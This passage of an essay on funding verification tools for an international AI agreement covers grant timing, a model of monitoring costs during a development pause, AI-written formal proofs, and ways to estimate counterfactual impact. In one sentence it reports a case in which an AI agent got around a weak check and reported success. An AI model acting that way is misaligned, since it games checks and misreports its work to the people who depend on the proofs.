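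If governments want an agreement within two years, most spending on new hardware will produce results too late. The funder would do better to train inspectors, prepare registers of chips, and adapt security features that data centres already have. Registers are especially urgent because chips become harder to trace as owners resell them. With ten years, developers have time to build enclosures, let experts attack them, and try again.

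A longer timescale also changes what the tools must do. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a given model by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would have taken roughly 1,000 in 2024. By the time a treaty is ready, a sensor designed only for the largest data centres could miss training done in smaller ones.

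Nobody knows the date, so a funder has to weigh the possibilities. Imagine that a grant for inspection adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success if governments want an agreement in two years, but only 3 points if they want it in ten, because the inspectors might have left or governments might have trained their own. A grant for enclosures adds nothing in two years and 10 points in ten. If p is the probability of the early date, the two grants are equally good when:

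**15p + 3(1 − p) = 10(1 − p)**

That gives p = 32%. Above that, inspection is the better choice, even though the later date may still be more likely.

Timing matters after governments sign, too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the follower could catch up faster if it secretly resumed work. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and deterring the follower takes more and more monitoring:

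**Monitoring needed = 0.383 / months available to respond**

The model measures monitoring by the expected number of times a month it would expose a cheating country. The 0.383 reflects how tempting it is to cheat. In Gan's example, each country gains enough from the pause to pay for a detection rate of at most 0.056 a month, so the agreement stops being worthwhile in month 18.9, when the response time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

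Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the exact months mean little. The cost covers only resources, not the secrets that monitoring might reveal. But the mechanism gives funders a reason to consider running costs as well as whether a tool works. That favours commercial adaptation, since a company that sells a tool to thousands of customers can usually make it cheaply.

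### What AI-assisted research makes scarce

AI is rapidly cutting the cost of writing software and proving that it is correct. Verification needs both.

Such proofs used to take a lot of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives the example of seL4, a kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Its 8,700 lines of code needed about 165,000 lines of proof, and rechecking it after one change took about a person-year.

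Two MIT researchers, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, have now verified another kernel, xv6, in 102 days, with AI agents writing the proofs. Their paper, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), reports that this time included building the proof framework from scratch. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the work uncovered 11 bugs in it. People still designed the overall plan and much of the specification, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

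Estimates of the cost of verifying software vary widely with the task. In a test of AI agents on whole software projects, *Vero* (2026) found that the most capable configuration cost $106 per fully verified project, compared with $182 to $464 for the others. For seL4, a much larger system, *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates a cost of $0.9 million to $1.8 million, based on 70,000 to 140,000 separate statements to prove and one AI prover's average price of $12.60 per statement.

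Cheaper proofs don't help if they prove the wrong thing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct, but that still had some defects. In one case the proof was valid, but nobody had specified the property that mattered. In another, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that machine-checked proof has become economical, but that AI alone has not made proofs easier to trust.

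The xv6 proof doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another, and a state in a treaty would want that ruled out before letting a rival's software run alongside its best AI model. The proof also assumes that the chip behaves in a certain way, so it would no longer apply if a state secretly altered the chip. A funder could therefore pay security experts to write down exactly what a verification device must guarantee, and leave more of the proving to AI.

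Some of the proving already has commercial backing. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) covers a central part of the new proof system from StarkWare, a blockchain company, though it calls formal proof "a significant undertaking". *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) applies two companies' AI provers to components of commercial zero-knowledge systems. A general grant for such work therefore risks crowding out private money.

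As software gets cheaper, other costs take up a larger share of a project's budget. A $2 million project might spend $1.2 million on software and proofs, $0.5 million on hardware and $0.3 million on outside attackers. If AI cuts the cost of software and proofs by 90%, the total falls to $0.92 million, and hardware's share rises from 25% to 54%. If software and proofs were free, the project would still cost $0.8 million.

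IFP already calls access to advanced AI hardware a "major bottleneck" for prototypes. An AI agent can design a better tamper test, but running it still requires a server that the testers are allowed to break. AI could also do some of the inspecting. IFP describes a trusted AI system that would examine another party's secrets, report only whether it had found a breach, and then wipe its memory. Both sides would have to trust the hardware it ran on, and a government would have to give it access.

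Legal mandates could become even scarcer, because only governments can require companies to install a device or admit an inspector. This is an inference from the falling cost of software, because none of the proof projects tried to install equipment in a reluctant owner's data centre. If it is correct, a foundation could spend more on test hardware and trial inspections at data centres that volunteer, to give lawmakers evidence of what a mandate would involve.

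Falling costs are also a reason to delay some grants. If a $1 million program will cost $100,000 in two years and nobody needs it before then, the funder should wait. Breaking hardware and negotiating access are unlikely to get cheaper as quickly, so those projects should start first.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

All these calculations depend on the chance of success without the grant. A funder can improve its estimate of that chance before spending anything by reading vendors' roadmaps, the internal plans that list future features and release dates. Roadmaps written before the funder announced its grants are most useful, since a company that wants money has a reason to leave the feature it wants funded off a later one. Even a planned feature may not ship. If a chip maker has delivered only six of its last ten planned features, the next one has perhaps a 60% chance of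 appearing without a grant, and a grant that guaranteed it would still add 40 percentage points.

Match funding can't screen out a company that would have paid for the whole project, so the funder could instead ask each applicant for the smallest grant it needs to go ahead. A company that needs only 10% of the cost must value the project at close to its full cost. But applicants will tend to ask for more than they need, and a funder that always chose the lowest request would favour projects that were close to going ahead without a grant.

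Staged awards let the funder stop paying once companies begin to fund the same work, as the manager of an ARPA-style programme can. But it is hard to tell whether the first award attracted the private money or the money would have come anyway. Long gaps between stages can also break up a small team, so the funder should decide on the next stage before the money for the current one runs out.

Once the grants are awarded, the most direct evidence of whether winners would have found other money comes from following up the highest-ranked rejected applicants, as Wallsten suggested. This evidence is imprecise in a small field. If six of ten such projects went ahead, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The rejected projects were also judged to be worse, so their rate may understate the winners' chances of finding other money. It may instead overstate them if another foundation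 supported the rejected projects only because the winners no longer needed its help.

Random selection removes the difference in quality between funded and unfunded projects. The funder sets aside the clearly good and clearly bad proposals, draws lots among those that reviewers rate about equally, and follows up both the winners and the losers. Detecting an effect the size of the one Howell found would take hundreds of projects, but if 80% of funded projects go ahead and only 10% of unfunded ones do, ten in each group would usually be enough.

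Even 20 near-equal proposals may be hard to find, since the 2024 round for flexHEGs had fewer than ten recipients. Several funders could pool their lotteries over a few years. In a field this small, the losers may also take jobs with the winners, which would make it look as though their projects had failed for lack of money. If an agreement needs both an enclosure and a network tap, a lottery between them could leave one unfunded, so the funder should draw lots only between rival proposals for the same part.
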